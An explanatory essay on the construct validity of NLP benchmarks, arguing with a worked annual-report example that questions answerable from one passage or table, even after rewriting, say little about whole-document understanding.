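# Construct validity of NLP benchmarks: what questions about one passage or table show about whole-document understanding

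## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure what it claims?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. Each question or task is called an item. In natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, the models are now mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written requests. Some benchmarks give the model a long document, such as a contract or an annual report, and questions about it. People who read the score usually want to know how well the model understands long documents.

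Psychologists call an ability that can't be observed directly, such as understanding, a construct, and they have argued for seventy years about how a test score can be evidence of one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark targets.

A benchmark with low construct validity can still give precise scores. It can rank models in the same order every time while measuring something other than the ability named in its title. Many questions in document benchmarks need only one paragraph, page or table. A high score on such questions is evidence of something, but there is dispute over whether it shows that a model understands whole documents.

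### From construct to claim

Benchmark designers name a construct, choose a task they expect to draw on it, pick a metric that turns answers into numbers, and make a claim based on those numbers. Bean and colleagues describe these steps for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning (they say "phenomenon" where psychologists say "construct"). The task is to answer the problems briefly. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. The claim is about how well a model reasons.

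A benchmark can fail to measure what it claims when its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, is poorly defined. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of its problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the benchmark doesn't score the two separately. A model gets zero on a problem whether it misreads the story or reads it correctly but can't plan the steps. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers across the field appear to go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument, with little effort to write down exactly what the concept covers.

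The task itself may also test something other than what the benchmark claims to measure. The problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning, so the benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator, and anyone who runs the benchmark without one is running a slightly different test. A more serious problem, found later, is that models do markedly less well on newly written problems of the same type, probably because they saw some of the originals, or something close to them, during training. Problems that originally required reasoning may therefore now partly test memory.

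The exact-match metric gives full credit for a correct number even when the model reached it by bad reasoning. In the image-recognition contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a model makes five guesses per picture and scores if one of them is the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that, for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is therefore a perfect answer, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer and some objects from the same street is an error. Such faults do not cancel out over many items, because low validity produces systematic error, which pulls the observed score away from the true one (*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, 2023).

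Finally, validity depends on the claim, which people can broaden without changing the items or the scores. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they ask for more care when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

### Where the idea came from

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. This was easy for some tests. An employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with later performance. A teacher can check whether a class can spell by testing a fair sample of the words it was meant to learn. Personality tests had neither a trustworthy outcome to check against nor a complete list of behaviours to sample from, and a subcommittee studying them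 came up with the term construct validity.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), two of the committee's members, explained construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating need report only that correlation and the conditions of the experiment. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

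So the tester collects more facts. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition reading hard to defend. No single result proves the anxiety reading, but the whole pattern supports it, including the lack of correlation where theory predicted none. Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from such a web of relations, which they called a nomological network.

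In the decades that followed, testers came to treat content, criterion and construct validity as three separate kinds, any of which could substitute for the others. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one kind, construct validity, and that the rest are lines of evidence for it. He also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which remains controversial. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with critics who think this makes the concept so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Only the narrower part of Messick's view, about what a score means, is needed for the debate over document benchmarks.

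### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

In 1995 Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two threats that he thought were at work in every assessment.

Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a school wants to know how well its pupils read and interpret stories, but tests them only on half-page fables. The results don't show whether a child who does well on these can also follow a character through a novel, because no item required it.

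Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example from reading tests is a passage that some readers already know well, so they can answer from memory and score too high. He called this irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that weak readers who know the subject fail it.

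Messick warned that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", because it depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics should not affect scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader competence that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Document benchmarks raise the same difficulty. Skill at locating the right page should not affect the score if the tester cares only about how a model interprets what it reads, but it is most of the construct if the tester wants to know whether the model can look things up.

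### Kinds of evidence

Papers on benchmarks often use the older names for kinds of validity, which now refer to kinds of evidence. Face validity is whether a test looks at first glance like a test of the construct. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important aspects of the construct. Ecological validity is whether the test resembles the real settings in which people will rely on the ability. Convergent validity is whether scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct. Discriminant validity is whether scores stay distinct from scores on tests of different constructs. Criterion validity is whether scores agree with an accepted outside standard.

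Different kinds of validity carry very different weight. Face validity is the easiest to establish, but it can mislead for document benchmarks because a hundred-page prompt looks like a test of reading a hundred pages, whatever question follows it. Content validity takes more work because someone must first define what the construct includes. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that borrow questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

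Convergent and discriminant evidence should be considered together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, the agreement between the mathematics benchmarks is not evidence that they measure anything specifically mathematical. It may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

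Criterion evidence is the hardest to get, because there is often no accepted standard to compare scores against. For that reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence about dangerous properties of AI systems, leaves it out. Long-document understanding arguably lacks an accepted standard too. One could compare benchmark scores with how well a model serves accountants or lawyers on real files, but would first have to decide what counts as serving them well.

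### Why validity belongs to an interpretation

Validity is a property of the inferences drawn from a benchmark's scores, although people often speak of "a valid benchmark" as if it were a property of the questions. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American professional associations AERA, APA and NCME since 1966, applies the same rule. A researcher who interprets a score in two ways has to defend each interpretation separately.

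Freiesleben and Zezulka give the rule a compact form for machine learning:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F imply very little on their own. They imply more when combined with the right set of assumptions A, and a more ambitious inference I needs more assumptions.

The most modest inference goes from the items in the benchmark to further items of the same sort. For a model f, the error on a benchmark of n items is the average

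R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for the model's answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. This average is an estimate of R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the error one would find with an endless supply of items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the model has not already learned from the items, if the items are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization. A further step, extrapolation, leads to other benchmarks for the same task, and it requires evidence that performance holds up there. What they call conceptualization leads to the task as such, to "classifying images" or "understanding documents". It requires an argument that the benchmark captures the essential aspects of that task, that the data represent it adequately, and that the metric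 reflects success at it. A larger sample does not supply that argument.

When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet image collection by repeating the original procedure with new photographs, models did about 11 to 14% worse. But their ranking stayed the same, and it has also held on several other image collections. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but weak evidence of the error rate a model will have on other images.

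The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold a rival view, that validity belongs to the test itself. In their view, a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in the construct cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute and not merely behave as if it did. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary. The choice may not matter much for these benchmarks. On either view, one has to ask whether a model that is worse at combining information from across a document would get lower scores on these items. If it would not, the scores are poor evidence about that ability.

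### One report and three questions

In an invented example, a pump maker's annual report runs to 50,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. That is a little under 40,000 English words, or about 120 pages with the tables. On page 3, the chair writes that operating profit rose from £40 million to £48 million. A table on page 61 shows research spending of £14 million. In note 31, on page 112, the accountants disclose that the £48 million includes a one-off gain of £11 million from the sale of a warehouse, and that there was no such gain the year before.

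Question A: how much did the company spend on research? The answer is in one cell of one table.

Question B is whether operating profit rose, excluding one-off gains. It fell from £40 million to £37 million. To find this out, a reader has to compare the chair's figures on page 3 with the note on page 112.

Question C is whether the company's plan to halve its debt in three years without cutting the dividend is realistic. A good answer draws on ten sections: the strategy statement, the order book, the reviews of the two divisions, the cash-flow statement, the loan terms, the pension deficit, the building commitments, a pending lawsuit and the dividend policy.

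Before anyone tests the claim "this model understands long documents", Wallach and colleagues would want a more definite concept to measure. A reasonable candidate is whole-document understanding, the ability to answer questions that require combining information from across a document.

Question A hardly bears on the claim in that sense. If the model received all 120 pages, a right answer is evidence that it can find a figure in a long report and read it correctly, which is an ability analysts pay for. (If it received only page 61, the answer is evidence about reading a table.) A wrong answer is more informative, since a model that cannot find the research budget is unlikely to be able to weigh ten sections against each other. A thousand more questions like A would give a very precise estimate, but only of performance on questions like A. A benchmark made up of them may be a sound measure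 of looking things up, but as a measure of whole-document understanding it clearly suffers from construct under-representation.

Question B is relevant to the claim because no single page is enough to answer it, and a model that relies on the chair's letter will wrongly answer that profit rose. But two of the 120 pages contain everything needed, so a right answer shows that the model can connect distant passages, but not whether it understands any of the rest.

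Question C comes closest to what most people would mean by understanding the report, but it is also the hardest of the three to score. It has no stored answer to match, competent readers may disagree, and a fluent paragraph about the risks of corporate debt could impress a grader even if little of it was specific to this company. Bean and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which free-text answers are more realistic than multiple choice but harder and more expensive to evaluate. A benchmark built on questions like C has a stronger link from construct to task than one built on questions like A, but quite possibly a weaker link from task to metric.

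Real benchmarks often mix such questions and average the results into one score. Suppose a benchmark has ninety questions like A, five like B and five like C. A model that gets every A question right and every other question wrong scores 90%, and so does a model that misses ten A questions and gets everything else right. The average doesn't show that only the second model gave any sign of whole-document understanding.

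## What is a local question, and how do such questions enter document benchmarks?

A local question is tied to one passage of a document by its wording, by the evidence needed to answer it, or by both. Researchers call a question context-dependent if readers cannot understand it without seeing the passage or table it refers to, as with "What is the total in this table?" A question is a local-evidence question if one passage, table or page is enough to answer it, whatever its wording.

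The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The pump maker's annual report has examples of three of the four combinations, and a book with a running argument has an example of the fourth.

| | One passage, table or page is enough | The answer needs several parts of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Wording needs the passage | "What is the total in this table?" | "This chapter's argument contradicts which earlier one?" |
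| Wording is clear without it | "How much did the pump maker spend on research?" | "Did the pump maker's operating profit rise, excluding one-off gains?" |

Anyone can understand the question about research spending, but one cell on page 61 answers it. An author who deleted every question that refers to a specific passage would keep this one, and could end up with a benchmark of clear questions that each need only one page. The author would also delete the question about the chapter, even though a reader who knows which chapter it means still has to compare that chapter with all the earlier ones.

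*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) varied the wording of questions while holding the evidence fixed. It gave a language model a table with the surrounding text and told the model to write each question in two forms, one that referred explicitly to the table and one that didn't. The table alone had to be enough to answer either form.

Whether a wording is clear also depends on whether the reader already has the document. Retrieval researchers, who study how to find the relevant passages or pages before answering, apply a strict test. *VisRAG* (2024) calls a question context-dependent unless someone who sees it without any document could still find the one document in a large collection that answers it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) screened existing benchmarks with the same test in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* In their labelled examples,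 "What is the full form of PUF?" passes and "What is the date mentioned in the second table?" fails. *VDocRAG* (2025) uses a similar standard and classes most questions in seven collections about document images as context-dependent, with "What is the title?" as its example.

That standard is too strict for a benchmark that gives the model one long document. "What is the name of the corporation?" also fails Shen and colleagues' test, but it is clear enough to someone reading that corporation's annual report.

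A question can depend on context without containing a pointing word such as "this". *LakeQA* (2026) mentions a question from HybridQA, a benchmark of questions on tables and linked text, that asks about "the players". The question's writer was looking at a table of players from the Netherlands. Without the table, a reader can't tell which players are meant, and a search for "this table" would not find the question.

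### Clark and Gardner's count

*SQuAD* (2016), by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of the same name with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. In the standard test, a model receives each question with the paragraph that answers it. Clark and Gardner wanted to supply the whole article instead, but were unsure whether the questions would still make sense. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017), they made an early measurement of context-dependence by hand-labelling 500 random questions from the training set.

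Clark and Gardner found that 67.4% of the questions were context-independent, meaning understandable without the paragraph. Another 22.6% were understandable to someone who knows the article's title. For example, "What individual is the school named after?" is clear under the title "Harvard University". The remaining 10% made sense only with the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?" A reader who has the article can therefore understand about 90% of the questions. The sample had 500 questions, so chance alone could move the 10% figure by two or three points either way. Clark and Gardner do not report how often two labellers agreed.

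They also tested models on more text, scoring answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer and has a maximum of 100. A model trained as usual, only on paragraphs that contain an answer, scored 80.78 when given the right paragraph. When given several paragraphs, it picked an answer from each and kept the one with the highest confidence score. Its F1 began to fall with more than two paragraphs, because its training had not made confidence scores comparable across paragraphs.

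Clark and Gardner's most successful remedy, shared normalization, makes the possible answers in different paragraphs compete during training. The probability that the answer starts at word a of paragraph p becomes

P(a, p) = exp(s_ap) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(s_ij)

where s_ij is the model's score for word i of paragraph j, and the sums run over all the paragraphs sampled from the same article. A model trained this way scored 80.23 with the right paragraph and 72.37 with 15 paragraphs from the article. So two models that were almost level on the standard test were far apart once they had to find the paragraph themselves.

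Clark and Gardner considered a loss of about eight points a very good result, given that 10% of the questions are ambiguous without their paragraph. A model that usually scores 80 would lose eight points by failing one question in ten, but Clark and Gardner did not score the three groups of questions separately, so the match may be a coincidence. The model may have guessed some ambiguous questions correctly, for instance when an article describes only one set of reforms, and lost points on clear ones. On the clear question "Who was Warsz?", the ordinary model chose Maria Skłodowska-Curie, who was born in Warsaw, over the medieval nobleman in another paragraph.

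All 500 questions are local-evidence questions, because every SQuAD answer is a stretch of text in one paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions and found that only 13.6% required connecting more than one sentence. Clark and Gardner's 67.4% does not measure the share of questions that test the reading of whole articles.

### Writers who see one page

SQuAD's questions are local because of how people wrote them. A paid worker saw a single paragraph and was asked to spend about four minutes on it and write five questions. For each question, the worker highlighted the smallest part of the paragraph that answered it. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the worker's own words, and the designers disabled copying and pasting, but these measures affect only the phrasing. A worker looking at a paragraph about some reforms has no reason to say in the question which reforms,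 and cannot ask about a paragraph that is not on the screen.

Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) did much the same with page images in *DocVQA*. Their 50,000 questions concern 12,767 pages from the files of five industries, including tobacco and drugs. They chose the pages by hand and favoured tables, forms, lists and figures over running text. Workers saw one page, wrote up to ten questions about it and copied the answers word for word. Many questions were about dates, titles and page numbers.

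A second worker then answered each question and could flag it as ambiguous. But this worker saw the same page, where "What is the title?" usually has an obvious answer. The check could catch questions that were unclear on the page, but it was unlikely to catch questions that were clear only to someone looking at that page.

This approach is practical because anyone can read a page in a few minutes, and a second person can confirm the answer almost as quickly. To write a question like the one about the pump maker's debt, a worker would first have to read much of a 120-page report. Single images are also the right material if the construct is reading charts and tables. For *HakushoBench* (2026), annotators wrote one question for each chart or table from Japanese government white papers, under a rule that nobody should be able to answer it without the image. Those questions depend on context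 by design, and the benchmark's title refers only to charts and tables.

### Old questions in longer documents

The difficulty begins when a benchmark pairs questions written for one page with a longer document. Tito, Karatzas and Valveny (2022), in *Hierarchical multimodal transformers for Multi-Page DocVQA*, wanted a benchmark closer to office work, where most documents have several pages. To the DocVQA questions they added the pages before and after the one the question writer had seen. For documents of more than 20 pages (the longest had 793), they chose 20 at random, always including the page with the answer.

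The result, MP-DocVQA, has 46,176 questions with an average of 8.27 pages each. The amount of text per question rose from about 150 tokens to about 2,000, but the answers are still on their original pages. A survey by Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering*, therefore lists MP-DocVQA as a benchmark in which all the evidence is on single pages. With the extra pages, a model must also find the right page, and Tito and colleagues score whether it does.

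Some questions became ambiguous when the input changed from a single page to a longer document. "What is the title of the document?" was clear for one page, but in a longer file every page may start with a large heading that looks like a title. Tito and colleagues looked for words that signal this problem, but removed only the 3,824 questions that contained "document". They kept "What is the title of the table?" and "What is the title of this page?", although neither question specifies which table or page it refers to in a 20-page input. They also removed a question about the date of a meeting to develop "the overall structure of the document", although that question identifies its subject quite well.

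Tito and colleagues kept to single pages because, in their experience, the information needed for an answer usually lies in one block of a document, and this held for the questions their annotators wrote about multi-page documents. When they forced annotators to draw on several pages, the questions became very unnatural, unlike those people really ask. This is a serious argument for local-evidence questions, since a benchmark of contrived questions would lack ecological validity. But they give no figures for the trial, and annotators who are paid to invent questions don't need the answers to make a decision. A lender reading the pump maker's report might well ask about debt, pensions and dividends together without being forced to.

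### Language models as question writers

Many newer benchmarks use language models to write questions, often from one piece of a document at a time. For *DOCBENCH*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 229 documents averaging 66 pages, with the financial reports averaging 192. They used software to separate the text, tables and figures, then gave the text to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and the tables and figures to a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

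Their prompts ask for three question-answer pairs at a time, one easy, one medium and one hard. For a table, the questions should involve finding a particular entry, calculating, comparing, or reading across rows and columns. When related text comes with the table, the prompt adds that "the focus is still on the table itself". A hard question requires more work on the same table, so it is still a local-evidence question, like an easy one.

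Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter out questions that were too long, unnatural or impractical. People reviewed the rest, and seven practitioners refined the questions in their own fields. These steps probably removed many bad questions, but none was meant to bring in evidence from elsewhere in the document.

Some of DocBench's 1,102 questions are not local. Questions on text alone make up 37.4%, and some of these may draw on several pages, since Zou and colleagues do not state how much text GPT-4 received at once. Human annotators wrote another 350 questions, mainly of kinds that the model had neglected. One is "How many times does the report mention 'scientific ethics'?" To find the answer, 11, a reader must go through the entire report. None of the systems that Zou and colleagues tested reached 55% on the group of questions about details such as word counts and page numbers. But a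 question can require the whole document without requiring much understanding of it, since an ordinary PDF viewer can count how often a phrase appears.

Asking a model for self-contained questions helps only partly. For *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025), a model was given one page at a time and told to write ten questions on it, imagining a user who had not seen the page. Many of the questions still contained phrases such as "in Figure 5". Others were too broad, such as one about net revenue in 2020 that did not name the company. Questions that followed the instructions were better worded, but their evidence was still on the page the model had been given.

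A question writer, human or machine, who sees only one page also can't tell whether other pages answer the same question. Shen and colleagues searched whole documents for every page that answered their own single-step questions, and found an average of 2.91 per question. These are still local-evidence questions, because any one of those pages is enough to answer them. But a benchmark that accepts only the page the writer used will penalise a model for finding the answer on another page.

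Some designers combine local questions into harder ones. *VDocRAG* took a name, such as Denmark, from the answer to one question and searched for it in other questions. A language model then merged the pair. The merged question can require evidence from two places, in which case it is no longer local. Shen and colleagues object that many such questions in existing benchmarks simply link independent parts that a model can answer separately, so high scores on them overstate its reasoning.

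### One table among eighty

Suppose the pump maker's report contains 80 tables, each with a total in the last row. A question writer looked at the 37th table, wrote "What is the total in this table?" and stored that table's total as the correct answer. The input given to the model determines what the question tests.

If the model receives the report with nothing to show which table the question writer meant, it has 80 equally reasonable answers, and only one is marked correct. A random choice is right 1.25% of the time. The most sensible reply is to ask which table, but that scores zero. If ten of a benchmark's hundred questions are like this, a model that understands the report perfectly will score only slightly above 90 on average.

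The lower ceiling would not by itself change which model comes first, but models may guess differently. One may tend to pick the first table and another the largest, and the model whose picks happen to match those of the question writers will gain a few points. These differences are unrelated to understanding the report, so they are construct-irrelevant variance, the second of Messick's two threats. The points that every model loses are a case of what he called irrelevant difficulty.

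If the model receives only the thirty-seventh table, the question has one answer again, but the testers have done the searching. The score would be the same if the other 79 tables and all of the text were missing. As a measure of whole-document understanding, the test suffers from construct under-representation, Messick's other threat to validity, because it covers only the reading of one table.

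Models do not always have that remaining ability. In *VELD-QA* (2026), nine models received three retrieved pages per question. On questions about tables, they scored on average 24.6 percentage points lower when comparing entries, and 28.2 points lower when analysing them, than when only describing what was there. The gaps were similar when the models received the gold pages, which annotators had marked as containing the answer. Table questions made up 37% of the test but 62% of the questions that no model fully answered even with those pages. A benchmark that supplies the table can therefore be difficult and useful, provided that its authors claim to measure table reading. A question about a total printed in the last row is an easy test of that ability.

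In an intermediate setup, the model receives the whole report and the number of the table. *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, for example, includes a version of each question that refers to its table explicitly. The question then has one answer and the model has to locate the table, but it can do so by counting, without knowing what any table is about. To make the model search by subject, the question would have to name the subject, such as total spending on research. Several teams have tried to rewrite or filter their questions with this in mind.

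## Does rewriting a question that says "this table" solve the problem?

Rewriting a question that says "this table" can give it a single right answer, but the answer is normally still in the same table. Benchmark makers discard questions that depend on context, rewrite them to make sense alone, or forbid phrases such as "according to the table" when a language model writes the questions.

Discarding context-dependent questions is the simplest repair, but it loses the most questions. *VisRAG* presents a system that searches images of pages, and tests it on questions from six existing benchmarks. People sorted about fifty of these questions into clear and context-dependent, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used them as examples to sort the rest. Few questions remained after the context-dependent ones were discarded.

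| Source of the questions | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| PlotQA (scientific plots) | 863 | 4% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 63 | 5% |
| ArXivQA (figures from research papers) | 816 | 8% |
| MP-DocVQA (industry documents) | 591 | 11% |
| SlideVQA (slide decks) | 556 | 25% |
| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 718 | 26% |

With only 63 questions left from ChartQA, chance alone could move a score of 50% by about 12 points either way. The sorting is also a matter of judgement. "Where was the conference held?" is labelled context-dependent and "who were bothered by cigarette odors?" is labelled clear, although a collection of tobacco-industry files could easily contain several studies of cigarette odours.

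Filtering hardly changed the number of gold pages per question. In five of the six sources, every remaining question still has exactly one. The exception is SlideVQA, which had some multi-page questions from the start and averages 1.26 after filtering.

Rules applied while the questions are being written avoid this waste, but they can narrow a benchmark in another way. For *VisR-Bench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write most of their 35,571 questions on 1,286 documents, which average about eighteen pages. For questions on text, the model saw one page and had to imagine a user searching a longer document. The instructions ruled out ambiguous or overly broad questions and gave as one example a question that requires a summary of the whole document, so they also excluded questions about the document as a whole. Chen and colleagues state that every question in the benchmark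 needs a single page of evidence, although the paper's title includes the phrase "Long Document Understanding". The questions are suitable for the benchmark's main measure, which is whether a system finds that page.

### Rewriting 32,908 financial questions

Rewriting keeps the questions that a filter would throw away. The technique goes back to *Decontextualization* (Choi et al., 2021), which described the general task for sentences instead of questions. The goal is to make a sentence understandable without the surrounding text while keeping its meaning. For example, "She won it in 1903" might become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903".

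*T²-RAGBench* (Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 32,908 financial questions in this way. The questions came from four older collections that give the model the right passage with each question. Each passage is an excerpt from a company report that contains a table, usually with some surrounding text, and averages just under 800 tokens. One question asks for the liabilities acquired "for this plan" at the end of 2008, and a reader can learn only from the passage that the plan is a healthcare scheme taken on by the waste company Republic Services.

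The team first cleaned the data, for instance by keeping only the first question of each conversation in a dialogue dataset, since later questions depend on earlier ones. Llama 3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, then rewrote each question. The team gave it the company's name, its sector and the year of the report, which the passage often lacks, and instructed it to tie the question to details of this one document, keep the original answer correct and avoid phrases such as "according to the table". The question about "this plan" now names Republic Services and the BFI post-retirement healthcare plan.

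In one of two checks, Strich and colleagues gave Llama the right passage and had it answer both the original and rewritten questions. Its accuracy changed by less than five percentage points in each collection, which suggests that the answer to most questions is still the same number. But average accuracy could also stay similar if rewriting damaged some questions and made others clearer.

For the other check, four financial experts labelled a sample of 100 questions from each collection. They counted a question as context-independent if no other passage could give it a different true answer. 7.3% of the original questions and 83.9% of the rewritten ones met that standard. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Strich and colleagues call this substantial, though on a widely used scale anything from 0.41 to 0.60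 is moderate. Disagreement at this level can't explain so large a gain, but it does make the exact figure of 83.9% less certain.

About one rewritten question in six still lacks a unique answer. Strich and colleagues consider this negligible because they only compare search methods with each other. That is reasonable if the remaining ambiguity lowers every method's score about equally. The ambiguity matters more to someone who reads a score as the share of financial questions a system can answer.

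Rewriting also introduced some errors. The team inspected 1,583 wrong answers that Llama gave when it had the right passage, and traced about 6% of them to faulty rewrites. Nearly nine in ten of these rewrites asked for a percentage when the original question asked for an amount. A rewrite can also give away part of the answer. One original question asks for the "change" in the growth of Adobe's data-centre costs, and the rewrite asks for the "decrease". This hint doesn't raise scores here because the benchmark ignores plus and minus signs, but it would if the scoring counted them.

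### What the new wording does to the search

A question that makes sense alone can serve as a search query, and Strich and colleagues used theirs to test retrieval. A standard method that compares questions and passages by meaning ranked the right passage in its top three results for 39.8% of questions from three of the collections. The figure rose to 49.4% when they added BM25, an older method that counts matching words and gives more weight to rare ones. Llama answered 40.9% of the questions correctly with passages from this combined search, and 72.7% when given the right passage directly.

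Llama answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly without a passage. This is reassuring, because a company name and a year might have let the model recall a published figure from its training, an example of Messick's irrelevant easiness.

These results show that retrieval for the rewritten questions is far from trivial, but not how rewriting changed it, since Strich and colleagues report no retrieval scores for the original wording. Those scores would have been hard to interpret anyway. A search for "this plan" has no correct result, so a low score would mostly reflect the fault in the question.

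Some of the rewritten questions probably make the source passage easier to find than a real user's question would, because they repeat its wording. One original question asks for the value of free cash flow in 2009. The rewrite names Union Pacific, a railway company, and adds a definition of free cash flow that ends "less cash used in investing activities and dividends paid", a phrase that appears word for word in the passage. Another rewrite, about the energy company Entergy, mentions the "mark-to-market tax settlement sharing", the label of a row in the table. Naming the company and the year would have made each question clear without these additions.

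The reason such additions help is that many search programs give a word more weight the fewer pages contain it. In its simplest form, the weight of a word is

w = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of pages in the search and n is the number of pages that contain the word. Suppose "total" appears on 70 of the 120 pages in the pump maker's report, and "research" on 6. Then "total" has a weight of about 0.5 and "research" a weight of 3.0, so adding the word "research" to a question moves the right page up the list.

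If the company's own name appears on all 120 pages, it has a weight of zero, and adding it to the question doesn't help a search within that report. In a collection of 1,000 such reports where no other company mentions the pump maker, the same name has a weight of 6.9 and leads almost directly to the right report. A name also helps only if it appears in the searched text. The Union Pacific passage never names the company, so the borrowed definition helps a word-matching program more than the name does.

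Chen and colleagues tested BM25, which ranks pages by matching words. On their English documents, BM25 alone ranked the right page first for 64.7% of questions on text, 38.6% of those on tables and 24.3% of those on figures. In an eighteen-page document, a random guess would be right less than 6% of the time. Word matching can thus find many of the pages without any grasp of meaning, though the best system they tested did considerably better, with 83.7% on text and 67.4% on tables.

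It would be wrong to blame rewriting for all of this overlap. People who write a question while looking at a passage tend to borrow its words anyway. One of the original questions in *T²-RAGBench* asks for the "total intrinsic value of RSUs which vested during" 2019, and the passage, from the chip maker Microchip Technology, uses exactly that phrase. (RSUs are shares that a company promises to its staff.)

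Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the overlap in *UniDoc-Bench*. They built 1,600 questions on a collection of 70,000 pages, and many of the first drafts contained phrases such as "in this report" or "in Figure 8". A language model rewrote each draft in two ways. The specific version adds the few keywords needed to identify the source. The obscured version keeps the details but paraphrases them, so fewer words match the source. In one of the examples given to the model, "hurdle rates" becomes "required returns" and "cyclical" firms become firms "sensitive to the economy".

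A paraphrase can make the question ambiguous again. In another example, the original question asks about revenue growth in a numbered figure. The specific version clearly asks for Company XYZ's revenue growth in 2024. The obscured version asks how XYZ's "financial outcomes" changed in 2024, which a reader could answer with profit, debt or cash flow. The instructions still present the obscured version as a good rewrite that leaves the original answer correct.

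Human annotators judged 98.25% of the questions in *UniDoc-Bench* self-contained, and the team revised the rest. This is higher than the 83.9% for the financial questions, but the standards differ. Under the annotators' guide, a question counts as self-contained even if it asks about the logo of "a major telecommunications company" that a document mentions in connection with personalization strategies. The financial experts would probably have rejected that question, since another document could mention a different company. Peng and colleagues do not report scores for the specific and obscured versions side by side, so their results don't show how much the extra keywords help.

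### One question, rewritten three ways

Suppose the table on page 61 of the pump maker's report is the thirty-seventh, and its last row gives total research spending of £14 million. The question writer asked, "What is the total in this table?" An editor could fix the question by giving the table's position, using the table's words or paraphrasing them.

| Rewritten question | Is there one right answer? | What leads to the table? | Pages needed |
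|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the total in the 37th table of the pump maker's report?" | Yes | Counting the tables | 61 |
| "What was the pump maker's total research spending on seals, motors and control software?" | Yes | Words copied from the table's heading and rows | 61 |
| "How much did the pump maker put into developing new products?" | Only if the report gives no broader figure | Knowing that research spending pays for new products | 61 |

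The version with the table's position is unambiguous, but no ordinary reader would ask it. If the report numbers its tables, a search for the number would find the right one. The version with copied words sounds more natural, and its table is easy to find for the same reason as in the Union Pacific question. The paraphrase is the best test of search by meaning, but it is also the riskiest version, because the report might say elsewhere that new products cost £19 million including factory equipment. A careful model could then give either figure.

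The three versions require different skills in finding the table, and a benchmark maker testing retrieval has good reason to prefer one over another. But the answer to all three is still £14 million without the other 119 pages, so a model can get full marks on each without understanding the chair's letter, the loan terms or the pension deficit.

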